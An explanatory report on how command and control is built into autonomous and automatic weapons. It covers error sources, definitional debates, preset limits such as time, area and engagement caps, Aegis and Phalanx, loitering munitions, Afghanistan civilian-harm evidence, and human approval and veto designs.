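# Reducing human and machine error in combat by building command and control into autonomous weapons

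## What can go wrong in an engagement, and where control can be built in

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated by a person, can select and attack a target without further human action. Some are decades old, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles and missiles that home in on radar transmitters. Newer ones include armed drones. Like any weapon, they can hit the wrong target, and armed forces try to prevent this by building command and control (a commander's authority over a force, and the means of exercising it) into the weapon and the plan for its use. Planners and engineers decide in advance what the weapon may attack, where and when, on whose order, and how someone can stop it.

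The result is a designed-in command structure, in which the hardware, software and operation's plan determine who or what may order, approve, change or stop an attack. The subject includes crewed systems with automatic modes, such as air-defence batteries, as much as uncrewed ones, and most of the evidence from combat comes from the crewed systems.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from choosing the target to the weapon's effect. An air-defence battery guarding an airfield might consist of a radar, a cabin with a crew and a computer, and a few missile launchers.

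The first step is detection. The radar can miss a small drone flying low behind a hill, or pick up a flock of birds that the computer then treats as an aircraft. Next, the computer joins successive echoes into a track with a position, a course and a speed. If two aircraft cross, it may attach the history of one to the other. Then a person or a machine has to work out what the track is. Speed, height and course help, and so does identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded query and treats a valid reply as a sign of a friend. But a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed sends no reply, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

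The decision to fire rests on the rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. A crew can identify an aircraft correctly and still decide wrongly, for example by firing outside the area their orders allow or by approving track 41 when they meant track 14. After launch, the missile may lose its target and home in on another object. Finally, the crew assesses whether the missile hit. If they mistake a hit for a miss, they fire again when only debris and a friendly fighter may be left in the area. Mistaking a miss for a hit lets the attacker through.

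An error early in this sequence can carry through to the later steps. If the computer swaps two tracks, the crew identifies the wrong aircraft from data that look sound, and the officer who approves the shot may be acting reasonably on what the screen shows. Someone checking late in the sequence can catch the error only if they have some evidence that did not come through the same radar and software.

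### Where the errors come from

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive that set American policy on these weapons, lists the causes of failure. It defines failure as any real or perceived loss of function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes fall into five groups.

| Source of error | Causes on the 2012 list | Example at the battery |
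|---|---|---|
| Human error | Human error | An officer approves the wrong track |
| Machine malfunction or misclassification | Malfunctions, software coding errors, unanticipated situations on the battlefield | The software classes a light aircraft as an attack drone |
| Failure between human and machine | Human-machine interaction failures | The crew believes the battery will wait for approval when it is in automatic mode |
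| Lost communications | Communications degradation | An order to hold fire never reaches the cabin |
| Enemy interference | Cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other countermeasures | Cheap decoys imitate bombers and draw the missiles |

(Jamming drowns a signal in noise. Spoofing feeds a receiver a false one.)

The grouping is a bit rough. Misclassification does not appear on the list by name, and an unanticipated situation can fool a crew as easily as a computer. Jamming is an enemy action that often causes a loss of communications. Still, the right remedy depends on the source of the error. Requiring an officer's approval may stop a misclassification, but it does not help if the officer never received the order to hold fire. Anti-tamper locks keep intruders out of the software but do not reduce operator fatigue.

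All these controls aim to prevent unintended engagements, a term whose official meaning has changed. In 2012 the Department of Defense's definition required actual damage to people or things the operators had not meant to hit. The department's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers force "against" persons or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend to target. On a literal reading, a missile that flies at an airliner and misses now counts, but did not before. Both versions also include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

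Whether someone "intends" to hit a target is best judged by what they believed the target to be. An officer who mistakes an airliner for a bomber and fires does intend to hit that particular dot on the screen, so if intent meant only that, the definition would leave out every mistake of identity that a human makes.

### The two opposite mistakes

An air-defence battery that never fires will never shoot down an airliner, but it will also let every bomber through. The Department of Defense said in 2023 that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It added that this "does not mean" reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

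The crew can make two kinds of error, attacking the wrong thing and failing to stop a real attacker. Because the evidence is imperfect, reducing one tends to increase the other. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 aircraft approach the airfield and 10 of them are attackers. If the crew fires only at aircraft that closely match an attacker's profile, it might stop 6 attackers and hit 1 harmless aircraft. If it accepts a looser match, it might stop 9 attackers and hit 12 harmless aircraft. As long as some harmless aircraft look like attackers, the crew can't stop all 10 attackers and spare the other 90 aircraft, however close a match it requires.

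The right threshold for firing depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that an approaching aircraft is an attacker, C the harm from hitting one that is not, and L the harm from letting an attacker through. The expected harm is (1 − p) × C from firing and p × L from holding fire, so firing does less expected harm when p is greater than C / (C + L). The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 90% if hitting a harmless aircraft is nine times worse, and 10% if letting an attacker through is nine times worse. At a 10% threshold, a crew following the rule will sometimes fire at an aircraft that is probably harmless.

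Although nobody in a control cabin does this calculation, and nobody agrees on how bad each mistake is, it helps in judging any proposed control. It separates controls that only move the threshold from controls that improve the evidence. A rule to fire only on a close match makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, while a second radar or a more reliable IFF set can reduce both. Waiting usually improves the evidence too, but the attacker keeps coming, so a crew trying to avoid the first mistake can make the second by waiting too long.

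Higher-level decisions about equipment involve the same weighing of risks. In a September 28, 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum is meant to speed up approval of these systems and does not change the rules for operating them.

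### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

Most of the debate starts from the American definitions, which depend on who selects the target. Under the 2023 wording, a semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense explains such a group as a discrete one, like a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a model of tank. The 2012 directive used the phrase without defining it. The operator decides which targets to attack, but the machine can find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target.

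An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Academic writers more often describe human control in terms of loops. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs that person's approval to attack, and "on the loop" if it can attack unprompted while the person watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, contains a similar distinction. According to Bloomberg reporters who reviewed it, whose account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*,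 humans initiate actions in current systems, while AI may initiate them in future ones "with human monitoring".

The two sets of terms match only roughly because the Pentagon's classes depend on who chose the target, while the loop phrases depend on what a person can do during the attack. A fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself after launch, is semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses its target, but the pilot may have no way of calling it back. The operator of an automatic anti-missile gun chooses no targets but can halt the firing. Which of them has more control depends on whether an error is more likely before launch or after it.

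Whether a weapon acts autonomously also depends on how a force uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission alone, with an "operator on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each attack, so Just Security describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs the drone's strikes. Inspecting a Kargu-2 would not settle the dispute, because it is about how the drone was used.

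Other disputes concern how much the word "autonomous" should cover. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American definition the "standard" view and object that it is too broad. It covers landmines and, read literally, attack dogs and human soldiers. It also excludes a weapon that is temporarily broken, because a broken weapon cannot select anything. The British defence ministry's 2017 definition, since replaced, took the rival "demanding" view. It required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let the ministry declare that it had no such weapons. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard also take the demanding view, requiring a machine that can change its own internal states and perhaps also the rules by which it changes them. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could test such a weapon well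 enough to use it lawfully, so adopting this definition would settle the legal argument in advance. They instead amend the standard definition to cover a machine-based weapon that, if it is working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time.

A broad definition of autonomous weapons is more useful for studying error because it includes old automatic air defences, which provide most of the cases in which anyone can check how the controls performed.

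The last dispute is about what counts as the weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that software which merges sensor data and assigns targets should itself count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. They wrote after a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. Lundgren and Wood's draft of November 2026 still quotes the directive's 2023 text as the American definition. Bondar and Mande have a point about error, whether or not one accepts the label. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe decision-support software that assembles the picture of the battlefield and ranks courses of action for a commander. A mistake in that software comes before the battery's radar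 detects anything, and a human may approve the resulting strike in good faith.

### Design, planning and the engagement itself

The Pentagon requires that its weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this does not require an operator to be in constant control. People can exercise judgment when engineers design the weapon, when commanders plan an operation, and during the engagement.

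Engineers have years to design and test a system, but they know nothing about the particular day someone will use it. Under the 2023 directive, the system must complete an engagement within a time and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version had only the time limit. Engineers also build the screens and switches, and the Department of Defense wants these to make clear which actions the operator takes and which the system takes.

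Commanders planning an operation have hours or days. They can find out that a relief flight is due at noon, keep the battery out of automatic mode until the flight has passed, and choose a launch site from which the missiles cannot reach the border. The crew in the cabin has the most recent information but may have less than a minute to use it. A software limit is unaffected by fatigue, but it cannot take account of a hospital that opened last week. The crew can do so if they know about the hospital and have time to act.

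A precaution belongs to a designed-in command structure only if something in the system or the plan enforces it. Suppose a general orders a battery not to fire at anything north of a river. If the crew simply has to remember the order, it is not part of the structure. It becomes part of the structure if engineers have given the software a boundary and the crew enters the river as that boundary, or if the plan gives a second officer, who watches a map of the river, the key without which nothing launches. Training alone is not part of the structure, since it cannot stop a shot by itself, but it still matters a great deal because crews have to set the boundary correctly.

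### A homing missile fired at an expected target

Under these definitions, it is unclear whether a human has selected the target when a missile finds it after launch. For example, a warship's crew may know that an enemy vessel was at a certain spot and fire a missile towards that spot. When the missile gets close, it switches on its seeker, the sensor in its nose, and homes in on a ship it finds there.

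The Department of Defense counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it searches, contains only targets an operator selected. The department's 2012 text had the same clause. Neither version gives a minimum probability.

A longer missile flight can make it more likely that other ships are in the area where the target might be. As a rough example, a missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour takes ten minutes to cover 150 kilometres. In that time, a target ship moving at 30 knots can travel about 9 kilometres in any direction, so it may be anywhere in a circle of some 270 square kilometres. If other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 500 square kilometres, and the seeker searches the whole circle, the chance that no other ship is inside is about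 58%. Doubling the flight time makes the circle four times as large and reduces that chance to about 12%. In an empty ocean, the chance would be close to 100% for both flight times.

So the same missile may fit the semi-autonomous class in one sea and hardly fit it in another. Planning keeps it in that class through a shorter firing range, a recent report of the target's position and a narrower search arc for the seeker. The control is part of a designed-in command structure if the crew sets that arc in the missile, or if the plan forbids launch without a report less than five minutes old and an officer holds the launch key until it arrives. A crew's learned habit of being careful in busy waters is not part of that structure.

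The case is easier to classify if nobody has located a particular ship and the crew fires because enemy frigates often pass that way. The crew has then chosen only a type of target and a place, and under the 2023 definition a type is not a specific target group. The missile selects the target, so it is an autonomous weapon for that shot, regardless of what its makers call it.

An example from Just Security falls between the two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition contains no rule on how long a human's selection remains valid, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. But once the drones have to work out which tanks belonged to the original formation, it is hard to maintain that a person has selected each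 one. The requirement to stop or ask again outside the intended time and area would help here if the brigade's commander had set limits tight enough to take effect when the formation broke up.

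## Limits fixed before the weapon is activated

A commander can guard against a case like the scattered tank formation by restricting the drones before launch. These limits fix what kind of target a weapon may attack, where, for how long, how many times and in which mode. They hold even when nobody is watching the weapon, but they depend on what people knew when setting the limits.

### Limits inside the weapon

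The most basic limit is on target type. Engineers define the type by features the weapon's sensors can measure, such as the pulse pattern of a radar transmitter, the noise of a ship's propellers or the outline of a hull in an infrared image. The limit keeps a weapon built to destroy radars from attacking lorries. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, lists missiles, tactical aircraft and armoured vehicles among the targets that are easier to tell from civilian objects. But a type limit cannot separate friendly from enemy equipment when both sides use the same model. Both armies in Ukraine drive T-72 tanks, so a weapon that recognised the T-72 perfectly could still hit friendly ones.

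A geographic boundary guards against attacking a plausible target in the wrong place. It is usually a shape on a map, and engineers have to decide which position the weapon's computer checks against it. If the computer checks the target's position, a bomb that throws fragments 50 metres can strike a vehicle 20 metres inside the line and injure people on the other side. The check also depends on accurate navigation. If an enemy spoofs the satellite signal and shifts the weapon's estimate of its own position by 2 kilometres, the boundary in effect shifts too, and the weapon needs a second means of navigation to detect the error.

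Time limits are meant to keep a weapon from acting on outdated information, but whether they do depends on when the clock starts. Suppose a drone has a 20-minute limit that runs from launch. If it launches an hour after the scouts report, it may attack on information that is 80 minutes old. Starting the clock at the scouts' last sighting avoids this.

A cap on the number of engagements limits how often a weapon can repeat an error before a person looks at the results, though it doesn't make any single attack more accurate. Without a cap, a battery with 16 missiles can make the same mistake 16 times, while a drone with one warhead is already limited to one attack. A cap becomes dangerous when the enemy fires many missiles at once, because a battery limited to four engagements will let the fifth missile through.

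The operating mode determines which steps the machine performs alone. A crew might keep a battery in a mode that requires approval and switch to automatic only when a warning of attack arrives. Automatic fire is hardest to justify in quiet periods, when an unidentified aircraft is probably harmless. A crew can also forget which mode is active, which is one reason the Department of Defense wants displays to give operators "transparent feedback on system status".

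A no-strike list gives the coordinates of places the weapon must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. Software can reject any aim point within a set distance of a listed place. The list protects only the places planners have entered, and it does little to protect ambulances and columns of refugees, because they move.

Weapons can be built to destroy or disarm themselves if they find no target or outlast their purpose. A 1907 Hague convention banned torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing, as well as drifting contact mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A 1996 treaty protocol on landmines set limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still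 works after 120 days.

A drone that blows itself up in the air drops fragments on whatever is below, while one that disarms itself leaves its explosive on the ground.

### Limits that the plan adds

A weapon needs different limits on different days, and many of these come from the plan of the operation. Air planners set corridors, which are lanes with fixed heights and directions for friendly aircraft, and air-defence crews hold fire on aircraft that keep to them. A corridor helps a pilot whose transponder has failed, but it also helps an enemy pilot who finds out where it is, and it doesn't help a damaged aircraft that cannot stay inside it. CNA notes that planners had set up no return corridors for the area where an American Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter in Iraq in April 2003.

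For attacks on the ground, planners divide the map into areas with different rules for firing. In a free-fire area, units may fire without first coordinating with the headquarters that established it. In a restrictive fire area, they must follow stated conditions or get that headquarters' agreement. In a no-fire area, they generally need approval for any attack, except in self-defence.

The name "free-fire area" is misleading. Forces can fire into the area without further coordination, but the law of war still applies, so a farmer there has the same protection as anywhere else. Human soldiers learn this in training. If an engineer programmed a weapon to attack anything in the area, the instruction would amount to an order to commit war crimes.

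Air-defence units also work under a weapons control order, which a commander can change within minutes as the threat rises or falls. American forces use three such orders.

| Order | Aircraft identified as friendly | Unidentified aircraft | Aircraft identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Hold fire | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Hold fire | Hold fire | May fire |
| Weapons hold | Hold fire | Fire only in self-defence or on a formal order | Fire only in self-defence or on a formal order |

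The orders differ in how much evidence a crew needs before firing. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly, so a friendly pilot with a broken transponder is in danger. Under "weapons tight", the crew may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, so an unidentified bomber may get through. Changing the order moves the threshold for firing without improving the evidence. A commander might reasonably choose "free" when no friendly aircraft are flying, and "tight" an hour later when they return.

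A weapons control order is part of the command and control built into the weapon if the crew enters it into the battery's computer and the computer then blocks shots at unidentified aircraft, but not if an officer only hears "tight" on the radio and has to remember it.

### Aegis and Phalanx

Warships have some of the most elaborate preset limits in service because their crews may have less than a minute's warning of a sea-skimming missile. Aegis, the air-defence system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The crew enters the captain's criteria in advance as "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about radar tracks.

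In an invented example of a statement, the system engages a track if it is within 30 kilometres, below 300 metres, faster than 250 metres per second, closing on the ship and without a valid IFF reply. Some statements assign an identity to a track and others govern whether and how the ship engages it. The crew can prepare sets of statements for different situations and switch them on or off, so a ship leaving a crowded strait for the open ocean can change its criteria without new software.

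Each statement works together with a mode. Published accounts name and count the modes differently, but they describe a range. In manual operation, people direct each engagement. In the middle modes, the computer prepares more of the engagement and a person still has to act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic mode, usually called auto-special, the ship fires at any track that meets the criteria unless someone stops it. The captain thus decides beforehand which kinds of track the computer may engage alone. (When the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, it did so on its captain's decision and not in an automatic mode.)

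Combining several conditions can greatly reduce attacks on harmless aircraft while still letting the ship engage most missiles. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a statement has five conditions, and that an attacking missile meets each one 98% of the time and a harmless aircraft 20% of the time. If the conditions are independent, the ship engages about 90% of the missiles and about 1 in 3,000 harmless aircraft.

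But the conditions are not independent. A friendly fighter with a failed transponder, flying home fast, low and straight toward the ship, could meet all five at once. A doctrine statement is weakest in the rare case where a harmless aircraft matches a missile on every condition the crew listed.

Phalanx has a simpler set of limits. It is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, and it serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the final 2 kilometres in under seven seconds, which leaves too little time for the crew to discuss whether to fire. In automatic mode the gun searches, tracks, evaluates the threat, fires and checks for a hit. Its computer tests whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is within set bounds and whether it could still hit the ship. The gun has no IFF, so it can fire on a friendly aircraft that meets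 those tests. Its short range is also a geographic limit, and planners can keep friendly aircraft outside it.

In June 1996 the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 aircraft towing a practice target for it. Both airmen survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear of the gun's engagement zone. The gun had attacked the kind of object it was built to attack, and the error was in a part of the plan that depended on one person's timing.

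### Loitering munitions and the size of the search area

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into the target. In many models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. Others can search without an operator. Israel's Harpy, for example, homes in on radar transmitters.

A munition that searches alone accepts only certain sensor readings as a target. Its operators program where it searches, its fuel limits how long it can fly, and its single warhead allows one attack. If it finds no target, it may destroy itself or, in some models, return.

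The size of the search area strongly affects the risk of error. Suppose a munition searches 40 square kilometres for a missile launcher, and the area contains 20 civilian vehicles that somewhat resemble one, or 0.5 per square kilometre. The munition inspects each vehicle once, with a 1% chance of a false match each time. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Halving the area leaves 10 such vehicles and lowers the chance to about 10%.

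The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a false match on one vehicle does not change the chance of a false match on the next. In practice, the 20 vehicles may include a dozen crane lorries of the same model. If the software misidentifies that model as a launcher, it will probably do so every time. In the extreme case, where either all 20 vehicles match or none do, the chance of any false match falls to 1%, but any false match means that all 20 are identified as targets. The expected number of false matches is 0.2 either way. A cap on engagements is most valuable when errors cluster like this.

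The risk of a wrong attack also depends on whether the munition finds its real target first. If the software always recognises the launcher and the munition inspects vehicles in random order, the chance of hitting a lookalike first is about 9% when the launcher is in the area, and the full 18% when it left before the munition arrived. In this example, an out-of-date report roughly doubles the risk with the same weapon.

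If the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the 40 square kilometres, searching only half of that area halves the munition's chance of finding it. A better position report allows a smaller search area without reducing that chance, so scouting can improve accuracy more than drawing a tighter boundary from the same information.

### The American time-and-area requirement

The Department of Defense requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within the intended time and area, or else stop or get further input from the operator. The weapons must also stay within other relevant environmental and operational constraints, which could include limits on the weather they operate in or the types of target they attack. Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will comply.

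The standard is therefore the commander's intention, with no fixed number of minutes or kilometres. This makes sense for a rule that covers both a gun firing for four seconds and a drone searching for four hours, but it also lets a weapon comply while working within limits that are far too wide. If a commander intends a drone to hunt across a whole province for a day, the drone complies by staying in the province and stopping on time. The department separately asks senior reviewers to verify that a new autonomous weapon's design and concept of use account for risks to things that are not targets. That helps, but the reviewers approve a type of weapon and do not see each day's search area.

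A weapon can request operator input only if it has a working link and the operator has time to answer. It can end the engagement only if it has a safe way to do so, which a drone circling at altitude may have but a missile half a second from impact does not. The directive does not cover mines, even though they can remain active for longer than almost any other weapon.

The requirement may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline for the update was September 3, 2026, and no revised text seems to be public. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A munition that flies out of contact would not meet that definition after launch, however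 tight its preset limits. It is unclear whether the revised directive will apply the definition to individual munitions or only to larger systems.

### Limits on the weapon, the environment and the human role

The best-known classification of these controls comes from *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It divides them into controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment of use, and human supervision. The weapon's parameters include target types, time limits and self-destruction. Verdict, a technology news site, cites using a weapon only where no civilians are present as an example of a control on the environment, and the power to intervene in an operation as an example of supervision.

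The classification separates restricting the weapon from changing its environment. Drawing a line around a valley restricts the weapon but moves no one out of the valley. Closing the road into the valley, or warning a village and giving its people time to leave, changes what the weapon will encounter. In the lookalike calculation, a smaller search area and fewer civilian vehicles per square kilometre reduce the risk in the same way, but they require very different work from the force. Some environments need little of that work. CNA points out that civilians are rare or easy to identify under water and in air defence, but that air defence still carries a risk of fratricide.

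According to SIPRI, the main concern about autonomous weapons is that their surroundings trigger them and "the user does not know or choose the specific target". Controls on the weapon and the environment narrow the range of things that could trigger an attack, but the user still does not know which one will. For that reason, Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on an Australian site for military education, argues that a force needs to combine all three types of control. It says human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control while the weapon is in use, and that forces may need to run these systems at human speed.

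### Evidence from Afghanistan

The American campaign in Afghanistan offers the best evidence here that decisions made before an engagement can prevent mistakes during it. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused there to misidentification, in which troops attacked civilians they mistook for fighters. Humans chose whom to shoot in these cases, so requiring a human to pull the trigger had not prevented the mistakes.

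Several early attempts to reduce harm to civilians failed. In 2005, at President Hamid Karzai's request, the international force adopted rules for approving operations. Its commanders issued a directive on tactics in 2007 and redrafted it in 2008, but high-profile incidents continued. In May 2009 at least 26 civilians died at Bala Balouk, by American estimates. The new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, then made protecting civilians a priority.

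His force changed its planning to identify risks to civilians in advance and prepare alternatives, such as placing snipers in key positions so that troops in trouble would have less need for artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff put more effort into recording the "pattern of life", meaning what people in a place normally do, so that unusual activity would stand out. Civilian casualties from the force's operations then fell over time. CNA found no apparent harm to missions and no increase in friendly casualties, and says that missions became more effective in some contexts. It attributes much of the improvement to leaving troops with fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment.

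This evidence is decent but limited. It compares the years before and after 2009, but training, guidance and the commander's priorities changed along with planning, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The early failures suggest that written restrictions do little unless a force also changes how it gathers information and places its troops. Pattern-of-life work gives people better evidence rather than only requiring more caution, which may be why missions did not suffer.

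A preset limit might have prevented the mistake in one of CNA's cases. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and took them for an approaching enemy force. The vehicles changed direction several times and moved away, until they were about 12 kilometres from the American troops. Helicopters still attacked them as an immediate threat, causing 23 civilian casualties. A plan that allowed such defensive strikes only within, say, 5 kilometres would have blocked the attack or required someone to ask for permission.

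In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers saw four figures apparently digging on a ridge close to a position from which fighters had attacked them before. One seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one and wounded four, aged between 6 and 17. A limit on place or distance would probably not have helped, because the girls were where the soldiers expected an enemy to be, but it might have helped to know who normally cut grass on that ridge.

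CNA concludes that human control should extend across the whole process of choosing and attacking targets, and that focusing narrowly on the trigger misses most of the opportunities. Grounded Curiosity objects that earlier control cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. The Afghan evidence does not settle this, because soldiers and pilots still made the final decision to fire after 2009, so nobody there tested planning as a substitute for human judgement during the engagement. The evidence supports better planning in addition to that judgement.

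CNA's figures on drones are another good reason not to judge a weapon's likely errors from its specifications. One study found that the rate of civilian casualty incidents from drone strikes in Afghanistan was ten times that from crewed aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and small warheads. The analysts blamed a complicated command structure and poor sharing of information, and CNA restricts the finding to that period and context.

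### When the limit holds and the attack is wrong

A weapon can stay within every preset limit and still attack something it should not. Suppose planners check a depot at dawn, find no civilians there and give a munition two hours to destroy any military lorry in the yard. After an hour, villagers come to collect food from one of the lorries. That lorry is still the right type of target, in the right place and within the time limit. A shorter time limit would reduce the risk, and so would a sensor that checks for people near the target. But the sensor would have to distinguish villagers from soldiers unloading ammunition, which is much harder than recognising a lorry.

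Surrender is even harder to write into a limit. The law of war forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered, and a tank crew might show this by waving a white cloth or by turning the turret away and climbing out. The tank's shape and engine heat do not change, so a limit on target type still permits the attack. Restricting the weapon to objects does not solve this, since the crew may be inside the tank or next to it. An incoming missile cannot surrender, which is a large part of why automatic fire is easier to accept from Phalanx than from a munition that hunts tanks.

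The third problem is that the initial information can be wrong. According to NDTV, the elementary school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed an estimated 120 children stood beside a naval base. When buildings are that close together, a small error in the data can put a protected building inside the target area.

NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 is an older case of wrong records. American intelligence officers had the correct street address for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, but they picked the wrong building because they used a land-navigation technique unsuited to finding an address on a map. Planners then checked the aim point against databases of protected sites. Those databases listed the embassy at an address it had left several years earlier, so the check did not reveal the mistake. The bombs hit the coordinates the planners had supplied and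 killed three Chinese journalists.

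## Human approval, supervision and veto during the engagement

Someone watching the depot yard through a drone's camera might see the villagers before the munition dives. That helps only if the person has the power to intervene, can recognise the mistake and has time to act. Designers have three main ways to let a person intervene. The weapon can wait for a person's approval, attack unless a person vetoes it, or attack on its own while a person stands ready to halt it.

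### Approval, veto and halt

| Design | What the human must know | How long the human has | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for approval | Enough to be satisfied that this is the right target | From the weapon's request to the last useful moment to fire | No attack, so a real attacker may get through |
| Attacks unless vetoed | What the weapon is about to attack, and any sign that it is the wrong target | The length of the veto window | The attack goes ahead, right or wrong |
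| Attacks and can be halted | What the weapon has attacked so far, and whether the results look wrong | From the first visible sign of error to the next shot | Attacks continue until the weapon reaches a preset limit or runs out of ammunition |

The last column matters most when the operator fails to respond, for example because they missed the alert or were busy with another track. A weapon that needs approval will then hold fire, which spares an airliner but lets a bomber through. A weapon that fires unless vetoed will stop the bomber, but it will also kill the passengers on an airliner. Choosing between approval and veto therefore partly means choosing which of these mistakes an inattentive crew will make.

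Engineers often place these designs on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, which is close to the halt design. The even spacing of the levels is a bit misleading, because a human who doesn't respond prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

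An operator usually halts a weapon too late to prevent its first error. The Phalanx gun fires roughly 50 to 75 rounds a second, so a sailor who takes two seconds to react can stop it only after it has fired 100 to 150 rounds. A halt can still keep the weapon from repeating the error, much like a cap on engagements. The Department of Defense accepts this limited protection for some defensive weapons. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from its senior review if they fire only at equipment, such as missiles, and defend crewed ships or occupied bases against very fast or very numerous attacks.

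One weapon can combine the designs. In Aegis, for example, the captain can let the computer engage some kinds of track on its own and require human approval for the rest.

### A time budget for one missile

Whether a human can approve an engagement depends on how much time remains after the machines have done their part. In an invented example, a warship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away. The missile would arrive in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. The ship must intercept it at least 5 kilometres out, because debris from a closer interception could still strike the ship.

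| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile is 5 km away | 67 s | 22 s |
| Forming a reliable track | −6 s | −6 s |
| Identification, including IFF queries | −8 s | −8 s |
| Preparing the launch | −2 s | −2 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for a human decision | 46 s | 1 s |

The faster missile is three times as fast but leaves the crew only about a fortieth of the decision time, because the other steps take as long as before. An officer with 46 seconds can look at the track, ask a colleague about it and approve or veto the shot, but one second is too short for any of this. The crew therefore has to make its decision about the faster missile earlier, when it chooses the ship's operating mode.

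The decision time falls from 46 seconds to about 30 if the crew wants time to see whether the first interceptor hit and to fire a second (allowing 5 seconds to check the result). If the missile flies so low that the radar first detects it at 12.5 kilometres, only 4 seconds remain for a single shot. Earlier detection gives the crew more time. A radar aircraft that reported the faster missile at 50 kilometres would give them 29 seconds, so a commander who wants a human to approve each shot may gain more from spending on sensors than on a quicker approval screen.

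This kind of deadline is typical of defence against incoming weapons. A munition circling above a parked lorry can often wait ten minutes for an answer, and if nobody answers, the force can attack the lorry another day. Some ground targets drive away or hide, but the need for speed is a much weaker reason for removing human approval from an attack on a depot than from the defence of a ship.

### What a veto is worth

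The value of a veto depends on how often the operator catches an error, which a diagram of the system does not show. Suppose the machine picks the wrong target in 20 of 1,000 engagements. An operator who catches 80% of these errors prevents 16 wrong attacks, while one who catches 10% prevents 2.

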